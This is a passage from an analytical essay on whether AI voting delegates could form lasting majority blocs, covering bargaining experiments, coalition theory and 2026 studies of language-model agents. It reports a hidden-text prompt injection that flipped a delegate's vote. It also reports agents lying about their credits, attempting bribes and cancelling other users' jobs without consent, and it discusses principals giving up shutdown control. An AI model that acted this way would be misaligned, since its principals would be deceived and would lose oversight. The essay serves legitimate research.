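| All three share unequally | 16% |

When groups could keep their setter, more than half of the divisions left one person with nothing or almost nothing, and this happened to some people all four times. Groups with random setters excluded someone about 28% of the time. The first setter earned an average of 355 tokens over four divisions in groups that could keep their setter, and 265, almost exactly an equal share, in groups with random setters.

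The students could not make binding promises. They could only send messages before each proposal, to the whole group or privately to one person. One student wrote, "ok wanna 100/100 every time?" Setters who received private appeals to self-interest were about 48 percentage points more likely to exclude someone, while public appeals to fairness were associated with a 23-point reduction. Because the students chose what to write, the messages may partly reflect decisions they had already made.

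The students also rewarded loyalty and took revenge. When setters were chosen at random, a student who had just been excluded sometimes became the next setter, and left the old setter out of a two-person majority 83% of the time. When a former partner became setter and formed a two-person majority, it included the old setter 82% of the time. These habits would make the threat against C believable among people.

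Four divisions are not many, however, and the rules made it easier for the majority to last. The third person could never make a proposal as long as the setter and one partner supported each other, whereas D and E can always make C an offer.

### Private and public messages

Baron and colleagues gave outsiders more of a chance. They had 120 Columbia University students divide 60 tokens, worth $3, in groups of three. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Each division stayed in force until two members voted to replace it. A random draw chose the proposer each round, so the person outside a two-person majority could make an offer about a third of the time. Some groups could not communicate, some could send only private messages, and others only messages that the whole group saw.

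The table leaves out the first of each student's four games. A division counts as including everyone if each member got at least 10 tokens.

| Result | No messages | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members took most of the tokens | 27% | 51% | 4% |
| The division included everyone | 71% | 45% | 95% |
| Each member got exactly 20 | 49% | 31% | 90% |
| A two-person division continued unchanged into the next round | 17% | 58% | 0% |
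| A division that included everyone continued unchanged | 68% | 69% | 93% |

Private messages more than tripled the chance that a two-person division would survive into the next round. None survived with public messages, but there were only seven cases, because hardly any group that talked in public tried to exclude someone. The comparison uses two laboratory sessions for each type of message, but the differences are very large.

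Even with private messages, these majorities were far from permanent. If 58% survived each round, fewer than 1% would last another nine. The same pair stayed together in 71% of cases, including those where they changed how they split the money, but at that rate only about 5% of pairs would last another nine rounds. Two-person majorities tended to break up in rounds when someone suggested a 30–30 split, and Baron and colleagues think the suggestion probably came from the outsider.

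Words about betrayal or punishment appeared in only about 2% of the students' private messages and 1% of their public ones, and they did not help predict which divisions lasted. Appeals to fairness were more common and were associated with divisions that included everyone. A shared idea of fairness therefore explains the success of public talk better than fear does, although people can fear exclusion without mentioning it.

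### Programs that read each other

Software could make an agreement hold without any threat about later sessions. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. One program cooperates if the other program has the same text, and otherwise refuses. If both players submit it, they cooperate even if they will never meet again, because each program would detect any change in the other.

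A, B and C could each submit a program that votes for (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) if the other two programs have the same text as its own, and otherwise looks for a deal with D or E. C could not pretend to join and then sell its vote, because A's and B's programs would detect the change before voting. This would work even at the last session.

But C, D and E could submit three matching programs of their own, with 25 units for C. Tennenholtz's result, like the proof about exclusion, covers only a single player changing its strategy. The first bloc would be permanent only if something also prevented C from replacing its program before the next session.

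Delegates today also can't read each other's programs in this sense, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A could check that C runs an identical copy of a model, but it could not work out from those numbers how C would vote on every future proposal. A simpler solution is to have a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, cast C's vote for any division that gives 20 units each to A, B and C, and against every other. The others can check that code whatever the model's values are.

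Such code is adequate for dividing money, but many decisions require judgement. Suppose A, B and C have promised to support one another's "important interests", and a proposal comes up to move a bus stop. Someone has to decide whether the promise covers it. *An Organizational Theory of Political Parties* (2024) compares legislation to an incomplete contract, because nobody can write a bill that covers every issue and contingency, and concludes that long coalitions are neither easy nor impossible to form. Better drafting would help delegates, but if they leave the interpretation to a language model, they must again trust one another's judgement or an arbitrator's.

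### Deposits

C could also place a deposit with an automatic contract that destroys the money if C votes against the bloc. This would work like the bond that party members post, but it wouldn't require a party's history, staff or voters. The contract must have access to C's vote.

A deposit of 40 units is enough to make C refuse a single payment of 60, even if C expects no punishment afterwards. If it accepted, it would lose the deposit and the 20 units it would have received at that session.

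D and E can defeat a deposit of that size by offering C a lasting place in a new bloc. C, D and E now receive 20 units per session between them, and together they could take 60. Their gain of 40 per session is worth 400 units if $\delta$ is 0.9. D and E can promise to repay any deposit smaller than that over time and still leave all three better off, so C's deposit has to be more than 400 units, or 20 times what C earns in a session. The bloc could build up the deposit by holding back part of each member's share, much as a party rewards loyal juniors later in their careers.

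In general, the deposit must exceed $40/(1-\delta)$, so more patient delegates need larger deposits. At $\delta = 0.99$, it must exceed 4,000 units. A more patient C loses more from permanent exclusion, but it also gains more from a place in a rival bloc.

### One successor for three delegates

The most complete commitment would be for the three delegates to merge into one AI. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compares AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids that work but leaves them with managers and employees who may serve themselves. Dai thinks AIs could merge without this problem by building a new AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, checking it as they build it, and handing it everything they control. Dai expects this check to be much easier than proving what code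 an existing AI is running.

If A, B and C merged, their successor would cast three votes, and D and E would have nobody to bribe. Dai (2019) concludes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This undermines some people's hope that such laws would also protect humans.

A weighted average does not settle how the successor should divide the money, though. Suppose each original delegate wants as many units as possible for its principal. If the weights are equal, the successor will rate (60, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 20, 0, 0) equally, because both add up to 60. If A's weight is even slightly larger, the successor will give A's principal everything. The delegates would have to build in a rule for sharing, or goals under which each extra unit matters less than the one before, so they would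 still have to do the hardest part of the bargaining before they merged.

Merging also requires goals that the delegates can identify and combine. Current language models do not have an explicit list of values that an engineer could extract and average. Delegates could instead jointly write instructions for a new agent, but they could not be sure the agent would always follow them.

Principals' control over their delegates is a further obstacle. If C's principal can switch off its delegate, change its instructions or take back its vote, then A and B cannot rely on anything the delegate has signed or any successor it has helped build. Dai makes a similar point about AI safety, arguing that an AI that humans can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one they cannot, and may therefore lose out to AIs that coordinate better. The same control protects D and E, because C's principal can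 still accept their offer. Principals who want the income from a permanent bloc would have a reason to give up that control.

### Whoever signs first

Commitments also help delegates outside the majority. Suppose A and B keep C in their bloc only by threatening to exclude it, and D and E can offer C a binding contract that guarantees it 25 units at every session. C then leaves, because D and E cannot go back on their word and C no longer fears exclusion. Binding contracts would therefore break up a bloc that relied on threats alone. But once three delegates have signed a contract that none of them can leave, the other two cannot draw any of them away.

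That creates a race, because any of the ten possible trios could sign first and a delegate that hesitates may lose its income permanently. Speed could matter more than good terms, and a delegate that stopped to consult its principal would be at a disadvantage.

The race also weakens the bargaining position of those who are asked to join. If B does not know which trio will form, it can expect only 12 units per session on average. A could therefore offer B and C permanent contracts at slightly more than 12 each and keep almost 36. This is the same division as in Baron and Ferejohn's model of a single session, except that A would receive its share every time. The principals of B and C would win every vote but receive little more than an equal share.

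All five delegates could instead use the same kind of contract to protect one another. Before anyone knows which trio will form, they would agree to vote for 12 units each and against everything else. Each would give up a 60% chance of 20 units per session to avoid a 40% chance of permanently getting nothing. The average is 12 units per session either way, so any principal who dislikes risk should prefer the agreement. Only three delegates need to sign, because their votes are enough to pass the equal division and defeat every alternative, even if the other two refuse.

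The timing is difficult because once A, B and C know they can form a bloc, each can get 20 units by leaving D and E out, so none of them has a financial reason to sign an agreement for 12.

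## How language-model delegates vote and bargain so far

To form either the bloc that yields 20 units or the protective agreement that yields 12, delegates must find partners, work out what those partners will accept, perhaps talk to them in private, and keep their promises. Experiments with language models have mostly tested these abilities one at a time. Many used models much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so those models' failures are weak evidence about what later delegates will be unable to do.

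### Three representatives and one offer

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports the experiments that come closest to the division of 60 units. Three copies of one language model each represented a group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One copy, the agenda setter, chose a final offer from a fixed menu of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received its fallback. This mainly tests how well the setter can work out offers, because it has to predict who will vote yes.

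The first study used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, though each menu of eight plans included exactly one that would leave all three groups better off than the fallback. The setter made an opening offer, the other two replied with counteroffers, and the setter then made the final offer. Ali ran every game under both majority rule and unanimity, with and without messages accompanying the counteroffers, for a total of 24 final votes under each rule.

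| Result of the final vote | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| A plan passed at one group's expense | 15 | 0 |
| A plan passed that helped all three groups | 0 | 2 |
| The fallback stayed in force | 9 | 22 |

Every deal that passed under majority rule had exactly two votes and left the third group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity protected that group, but mostly because no deal passed. The compromise was available each time, yet the other two representatives never nominated it in their 24 counteroffers under unanimity, and the setter put it to a final vote only twice. In six further games, all three groups preferred the same plan, and it passed every time.

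To find out why the setter overlooked the compromise, Ali returned to the recorded games and asked setters for new final offers. Some setters received an aid with a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, a reminder of the number of votes needed, and an instruction to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, setters proposed the compromise once without the aid and nine times with it. Ali did not put the new offers to a vote.

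The next experiments did include votes, all under the unanimity rule. They used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each menu had four plans, and the group that stood to lose from the setter's favourite plan first publicly asked for a different one. The table shows one game.

| Plan | Setter's group | Requesting group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
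| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requesting group voted no, so everyone received the fallback. The setter got 41 points, when it could have proposed a compromise worth 57 that both other groups had reason to accept. Under majority rule, the offer of 77 would probably have passed. A setter that understands neither voting rule and just proposes its favourite plan can therefore do well under majority rule and badly under unanimity.

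In each of 60 games, two copies of the setter saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only one copy saw the counts in the last column of the table. The number of games that ended in a deal that helped everyone rose from 6 without the counts to 31 with them. In an earlier set of 60 games, where the reminder appeared only with the counts, the number rose from 1 to 37.

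The voters made no mistakes in the later set. They passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. In every game, that group had also requested a plan that helped everyone. But the voters' task was easy, since each saw its own payoff next to its fallback. The setters improved only to about chance level. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a setter choosing at random would have proposed one of them about half the time, roughly as often as the setters with the counts did. Those setters may have learned only to pick a plan marked "3".

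In each study, one model played all three roles, the payoffs were public, and every game ended with a single vote. Ali did not test the counts under majority rule. No representative faced the same partners in a later game, so the 15 exclusions under majority rule are not evidence that the same group would lose again.

### Finding a group and staying in it

Ali's menus listed the possible deals in advance. In a real assembly, A, B and C must first choose one another, although nine other trios would work just as well. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can settle on one of several equally good options. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer any number. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop and all of them then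 held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

Only 41.6% of runs succeeded, with rates of 46.6% in groups of four and 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Most failures were stalemates. For the larger of the two models, a warning that some agents might be malicious lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were malicious.

These rates may understate how easily delegates could form a bloc, because both models were small. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%, so much of the difficulty may disappear with better models. The agents also had to agree unanimously, whereas a bloc in an assembly of 16 needs only nine members. On the other hand, the agents had no conflicting interests, which probably made agreement easier.

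A group lasts only if its members stay. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six agents running on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. A formula gave each team a value based on its members' skills, minus a penalty that rose with team size, and members shared the value equally. An arrangement was stable if no single agent preferred to move to another team or work alone.

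| How the agents chose teams | Stable arrangements | Same answer to the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| A guided comparison of skills, costs and shares | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than making the best choice. An agent that keeps changing its mind damages its team, even though one that always prefers a mediocre team does not. In one episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team. Inconsistency would also be a problem for a voting bloc. If delegate C had an 86% chance of turning down each tempting offer, it would turn down ten in a row only 22% of the time.

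The teams were easier to keep together than voting blocs because no team gained by taking from the others, and outsiders could not offer a member more than its equal share to leave. The stability test also considered only one agent moving at a time, not three together.

More recent models also have trouble coordinating when they serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software releases. The agents did not vote, but they had to find one another, exchange information and settle competing claims.

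Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did.

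Paliskara and colleagues fixed many of the failures with simple changes. When they added a leader told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Without such instructions, agents like these seem unlikely to organise a bloc of 51, but much of what the teams lacked was a procedure, which the founder of a bloc could write as easily as a clinic could.

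### Promises, bribes and votes over many days

Without enforcement, models do not reliably keep their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announce what they will do in a game and then choose freely. Leading models readily broke these promises when it benefited them. Each game was played only once, so an agent that broke its promise had no later income to lose. A bloc member would be in the same position at a session that everyone knew was the last.

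*When Agents Lie* (2026) tracks promises and trust over repeated rounds, including in groups that mix models. It also reviews earlier work that bears on the threat to exclude C. In 2023, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after its partner defected once. A delegate that behaved this way would make the threat believable, since it would not take C back even if C offered to accept less. Another study in the review found that repeated play does less to sustain cooperation when partners keep changing, which would favour a bloc with fixed members.

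The longest experiment with voting agents let them make any deals they liked. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk openly, whisper or send messages, and they voted on rules, shared resources and punishments. A proposal needed 70% approval to pass. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models.

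| Model | Voting | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 |
| All four models | Most votes of any town, near gridlock | 3 |

In the Claude town, about 325 of the 332 votes were in favour. Nearly every agent was therefore on the winning side nearly all the time, which resembles the harmless kind of permanent majority. The agents may have shared the same aims, or they may have approved whatever came up. Despite this agreement, there were 18 confirmed cases of agents falsely telling others that they had run out of credits, more than in any other town.

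Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was a vote swap. In the other, an agent received credits for its vote, then publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits. Every bribe failed because the promised payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or someone gave the money back.

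Some agents looked for corrupt deals without being told to, but could not enforce them. A contract that pays automatically when a vote is cast would remove that obstacle. The results describe one representative run per town, though repeated runs looked similar overall. The developers of these models also sold stronger ones.

Agents can also make rules for one another by voting. In Niranjani, Kumar and Tan's *Internal vs. External* (2026), six agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by simple majority. An overseer also removed the worst performer every ten turns, which gave the agents a strong reason to turn on one another. No agent in the 30 runs proposed costly punishment, in which members give up something of their own to penalise a rule-breaker, but the agents' rules did include a 5% penalty for contributing too little.

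Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. That would weaken many agreements, but a bare majority can replace a member who defects. The agents belonged to two teams of three, so at first neither team had the four votes needed to pass a rule by itself. After the overseer removed one agent, the intact team could outvote the other by three to two.

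### Whether delegates vote as their principals would

A majority of delegates may not represent a majority of principals. Hall's trials in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* show how a delegate can understand its principal and still vote the wrong way. Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write a philosophy of corporate governance. When Hall asked the resulting delegate about a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, it recommended voting no for Hall's own reasons.

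Hall then hid text in the proposal that the model could read but people could not see. The text falsely described the proposal as a routine request backed by large investors and included an instruction to vote for it. The delegate changed its recommendation to yes. Hall notes that advanced models often detect such attacks, but this one worked after about ten minutes of effort.

A second delegate, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and the principles of the proxy adviser ISS, agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes to its instructions noticeably changed the agreement rate. Hall also reversed its advice on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney with visible text that called the subject a priority for institutional investors. These are one person's informal trials, but they suggest that D and E could break up a bloc without offering C 25 units if they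 could word a proposal so that C misread it.

Delegates also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how almost 11,000 survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. About 85% of their predictions were correct.

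Within some groups, the errors leaned in one direction instead of largely cancelling out as random errors would, and the predicted vote shares were wrong by 10 points or more. An error of that size could make a group that supported a candidate by 55% to 45% appear to oppose that candidate by the same margin. Qi and colleagues found that asking the model several times did not help, because it repeated its mistakes, and that telling it to be fair could double a group's error. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. A real delegate should do better because it would usually know more than six facts about its principal.

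An AI delegate needs information about the kind of representation its principal wants. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models vote on policy proposals for people described in short biographies. A model can vote differently for the same person when it is instructed to serve that person's long-term interests.

Principals may also choose to tell their delegates too little. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (December 2025) models a delegate's estimate of what its principal wants as lying somewhere between the truth and the AI's default guess. The estimate improves as the principal reveals more, but this takes effort, so nobody reveals everything. People who disagree reveal more because each has to counteract the other, while people who agree can rely partly on what the others reveal.

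Suppose two people choose a number from 0 to 10 by averaging their delegates' estimates, and the AI's default guess is 5. The results below use the cost of effort from the paper's numerical examples.

| What the two people want | How far each delegate moves from the default to the truth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | Two thirds of the way | 7 |
| 8 and 2 | Eight ninths of the way | 5 |

The pair who disagree get exactly the midpoint of their wishes, while the pair who agree get a number neither wants. The model covers averaging between two people, so it does not directly predict majority votes. But members of a comfortable majority could become careless in the same way, and their delegates would then rely more on the AI's default.

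### Blocs that nobody arranged

If many delegates share a default, they may vote together without communicating. Research on whether language models make the same mistakes gives some idea of how strong this effect could be. These studies usually measure the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together.

In several studies, models' judgments were so correlated that a group of them counted as far fewer independent votes than it had members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged the quality of answers had an average error correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the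 same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The most extreme case is *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), where three sources of AI trading signals had a correlation of 0.96 and were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models still share errors when they come from different families or receive different styles of prompt. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

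A short calculation shows how many delegates can act like a few. Let $n$ delegates each vote correctly with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who vote correctly, a measure of how much it fluctuates from one proposal to the next:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

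For $m$ independent delegates, the variance is $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of delegates, as in *Odds Law* (2026):

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation | Effective number in an assembly of 101 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, close to that of the ten judges, 101 delegates are equivalent to about five independent ones. If each delegate misreads one complicated proposal in five, a majority of five independent delegates would be wrong about 6% of the time, while a majority of 101 independent delegates would almost never be wrong. Adding more correlated delegates hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 5.

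These measurements probably overstate how similarly delegates would vote. The judges all answered the same question, whereas delegates act for principals who want different things. Even small differences in what agents read can lead them to choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between two resources. Giving each agent a different number to read, instead of giving all nine the same one, made their choices more varied and let more groups finish all their jobs.

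A shared default can decide votes even when the correlation between delegates' votes is tiny. Suppose all 101 delegates run on one model, and their principals' opinions on each proposal are as random as coin flips. Each delegate votes as its principal wishes nine times in ten, and otherwise votes for the side the model favours by default. The correlation between any two votes is 0.01, yet the default side wins 84% of the time. If delegates follow the default one time in five, it wins 98% of the time. The principals' random differences cancel out more fully in a larger assembly, so the default has more effect. With five delegates who follow it one time in ten, the default side wins only 59% of the time.

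In the assembly of 101 at that same rate, a principal who always agreed with the default would get their way on about 87% of proposals, while one who always disagreed would get their way on about 18%. The second principal would be close to a permanent loser, even though no delegates had made a deal. Having the delegates vote in secret without prior contact would not reveal the problem, because their votes would not change. An observer would have to compare the delegates' votes with what their principals would have chosen.

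Whoever writes the proposals could exploit this. Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes. Companies and activists would then study those systems, and wording that persuaded one of them would win all the votes it controlled.

### The missing experiment

No study has yet tested whether delegates will form a bloc that lasts across many votes and keeps excluding the same principals. Research on voting rules for AI agents has the same gap. *AgentCity* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison of such rules used only agents that voted sincerely and did not examine strategic voting, hostile blocs or repeated games with money at stake.

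Researchers could easily adapt the student experiments in which majorities formed and broke up to AI delegates. Five delegates could divide 60 units at each of 100 sessions, with D and E free to make C a better offer at any time. Researchers could vary the delegates' bargaining skill separately from their ability to make binding promises. If skill mainly helps outsiders, better bargainers should change majorities more often when promises are not binding. If binding promises favour whoever signs first, the same three delegates should keep winning even after D and E offer C more than 20 units. Running some groups on one model and others on several would help distinguish agreements from defaults that delegates share because they use the same model.

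## How a majority bloc entrenches itself, and who rules inside it

If the same three delegates kept winning, they could use some of their victories to entrench themselves, changing the assembly so that they would be harder to remove from power later. A, B and C have a reason to start early, while C is still turning down offers from D and E.

### Changing the assembly from inside

The simplest way for a majority bloc to entrench itself is to control who makes proposals. D can tempt C with 25 units only if D's proposal can come to a vote, and it can't once A, B and C have passed a rule that only A may propose. People seem willing to let the same person keep this power, since most of the student groups that could keep their agenda setter did.

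But the rule also weakens B and C. When D and E could make proposals, A had to treat its partners well enough to keep them. Without rival offers, A can give them far less, and in the game with a single proposal, 1 unit each was enough. B and C should therefore keep the right to replace A as agenda setter, but then either of them could join D and E to do so.

A bloc can also raise the number of votes needed to change a rule. If three votes are enough to repeal a decision, C could later join D and E to undo what it passed with A and B. To prevent this, A, B and C could make the assembly pay each of them 20 units automatically at every session, and require more than three votes to change that rule.

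Requiring four votes for a change would not quite be enough. B, C, D and E have 40 units between them under this arrangement, and together they could take 60 and divide it as 22, 22, 8 and 8. If a change needs all five votes, A, B and C can each block any division that gives them less than 20. The bloc then doesn't need threats or deposits, because D and E can no longer gain anything by winning C's vote alone.

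The requirement must also apply to votes on changing it. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) works out which voting rules would survive a vote to replace them. Voters in the model know how likely each voter is to favour a change over the status quo, but not which proposals will come up. A rule that requires $s$ votes for any change is self-stable if no rule with a different threshold would win $s$ votes to replace it.

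One example is an assembly of five voters in which no voting threshold is stable. A, B and C each have an even chance of favouring a change, D has a chance of 3/8 and E of 3/16. When exactly two of the five want a change, A is slightly more likely than not to be one of them, so A prefers a threshold of two votes. B and C also prefer two, while D prefers three and E prefers four. If the rule requires three votes, A, B and C can lower it to two. But two votes are then also enough to change the rule, so D and E will raise it to three again.

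A majority that wants to keep a rule therefore needs one threshold for ordinary decisions and a higher one for changing the rules. Many constitutions combine majority rule with a two-thirds vote for amendments, but Barberà and Jackson show that this can also fail. In one example, an assembly has 16 voters, of whom 11 are almost certain to favour changes and 5 are almost certain to oppose them. The 11 want to lower the ordinary threshold from nine votes to six, and they can do so because they make up just over two thirds of the assembly. Majority rule always survives if amendments need unanimous consent, because at least one voter will object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it.

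Unanimity can protect a fair rule or an unfair one. Barberà and Jackson say they are looking for constitutions that last, whether or not they are good. They consider only rules that count every vote equally, so their results do not cover a bloc that gives its own members two votes each.

A, B and C could also take away D's and E's votes. D and E could then no longer make C an offer, but C would lose its protection too. A and B would be a majority of the three remaining voters, so they would no longer need C, and C could no longer threaten to join D and E.

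A bloc might add voters instead. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, warn that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power would get the most votes. They suggest that AIs designed to do the bidding of particular people might have no vote of their own, since it would duplicate those people's votes. Limiting each principal to one delegate has a similar effect, as long as the bloc does not decide who counts as a principal.

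Finally, a majority bloc could choose the company that runs the delegates. If the bloc won a three-to-two vote to move all five delegates to that company, the company could read D's offers to C, delay D's replies, or update the model in a way that changes how E votes. The vote count would still look normal. In a large assembly, a small change to the model could be enough, because even a slight default leaning that all the delegates share can decide most votes.

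### Why a purge of five delegates stops at three

Once a majority can expel people, part of that majority can do the same to the rest. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models where this process ends. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the votes can expel everyone else. Expelled members lose their votes and income for good, which leaves more for the survivors to share. Nobody can make a binding promise, and everyone thinks ahead.

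If the members' votes are nearly equal but never exactly tied, one can find the groups that are safe from further expulsions by working up from the smallest.

1. A single member is safe.
2. Two members are not, because the one with slightly more votes will expel the other.
3. Three members are safe. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be the next to go, so it refuses.
4. Groups of four, five and six are not safe, because three members can outvote the rest and will be safe afterwards.
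5. Seven members are safe. An expulsion needs at least four of them, and a group of four, five or six would soon face another purge.

In general, if a group of $m$ is safe, every size from $m+1$ to $2m$ is unsafe, because $m$ members can expel the others and then be safe themselves. The next safe size is $2m+1$. Starting from 1, this gives safe sizes of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, or $2^k-1$ for each whole number $k$.

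Five delegates therefore become three, with 20 units each instead of 12. In the original model, a survivor's income depends on its share of the group's votes. The three delegates with the fewest votes form a group because that gives each of them the largest possible share, which puts a delegate with slightly more votes than the others at a disadvantage.

The safe sizes change if all votes are equal and a tie blocks an expulsion. Two delegates are then safe from each other, but a group of three is unsafe because two can expel the third without either risking expulsion next. The safe sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a group of five expels one member. Giving the chair a casting vote restores the first sequence, so a minor rule about ties could decide whether the group of five expels one delegate or two.

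Larger groups hold together because their members fear being expelled next. Any four of seven delegates could expel the other three and raise their own incomes from about 8.6 units to 15. Three of the four would then expel the fourth, and if that delegate foresees this, it will refuse to take part. The restraint is weaker when nobody knows who would be next. Each of the four would then have a three-in-four chance of getting 20 units. That averages 15, still more than 8.6, so a delegate that cared only about its average income would join the first expulsion.

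Fear of further purges no longer restrains a majority whose members can reliably promise not to expel one another. In an assembly of seven, four delegates bound by such promises can safely expel the other three. In an assembly of 101, 51 can expel the other 50. Without the promises, the assembly of 101 would shrink only to 63, because a group of 51 would not be safe from a further purge in which 31 of its members expelled the other 20. The fear of further purges would therefore protect 12 delegates whose votes the majority did not need.

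If C and D have secretly bound themselves to each other by contract, they can join E in expelling A and B, then expel E and take 30 units each. E would have refused to join them if it had known about the contract. Delegates could use the same kind of contract to promise never to expel anyone, but they would have to sign it before they knew who could form a majority, just as they would with the agreement to share equally.

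### Twenty-six votes out of 101

Some members of a bloc can control it without expelling the others. Suppose 51 of 101 delegates always vote together and choose their position by majority vote among themselves. Twenty-six of them can then decide every vote in the assembly. A proposal can pass even if the other 25 members and all 50 outsiders oppose it.

If the 26 form a bloc, a majority of 14 controls it. Forming another bloc within each new majority reduces the number in control to 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Each bloc works only if its outvoted members still vote as its majority decides. People tend to stop complying over time, but code that casts a delegate's vote automatically would continue to follow the bloc's decision.

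C would be unwise to join A and B on these terms. They could outvote C inside the bloc and take 30 units each, and C's own vote would help pass the division. C would be worse off than D and E, who also get nothing but are free to make other deals. A contract that guarantees C 20 units avoids this problem. But many decisions are harder to specify in advance, and the bloc must still vote on those, so its internal voting rule matters as much as the assembly's.

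*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) calculates how much power members gain from such blocs. A voter's power is the chance that their vote changes the result when every other voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. Each bloc casts all its votes for whatever most of its members prefer. The table shows four arrangements of nine voters.

| Arrangement | Power of a bloc member | Power of an outsider | Average |
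|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | | 25.0% |

In a group of nine voters with no blocs, three can gain power by forming one. The other six can then improve their position by forming two more blocs, but everyone ends up with less power than at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves them all worse off. It is unusual because the selfish choice is to cooperate with a few others.

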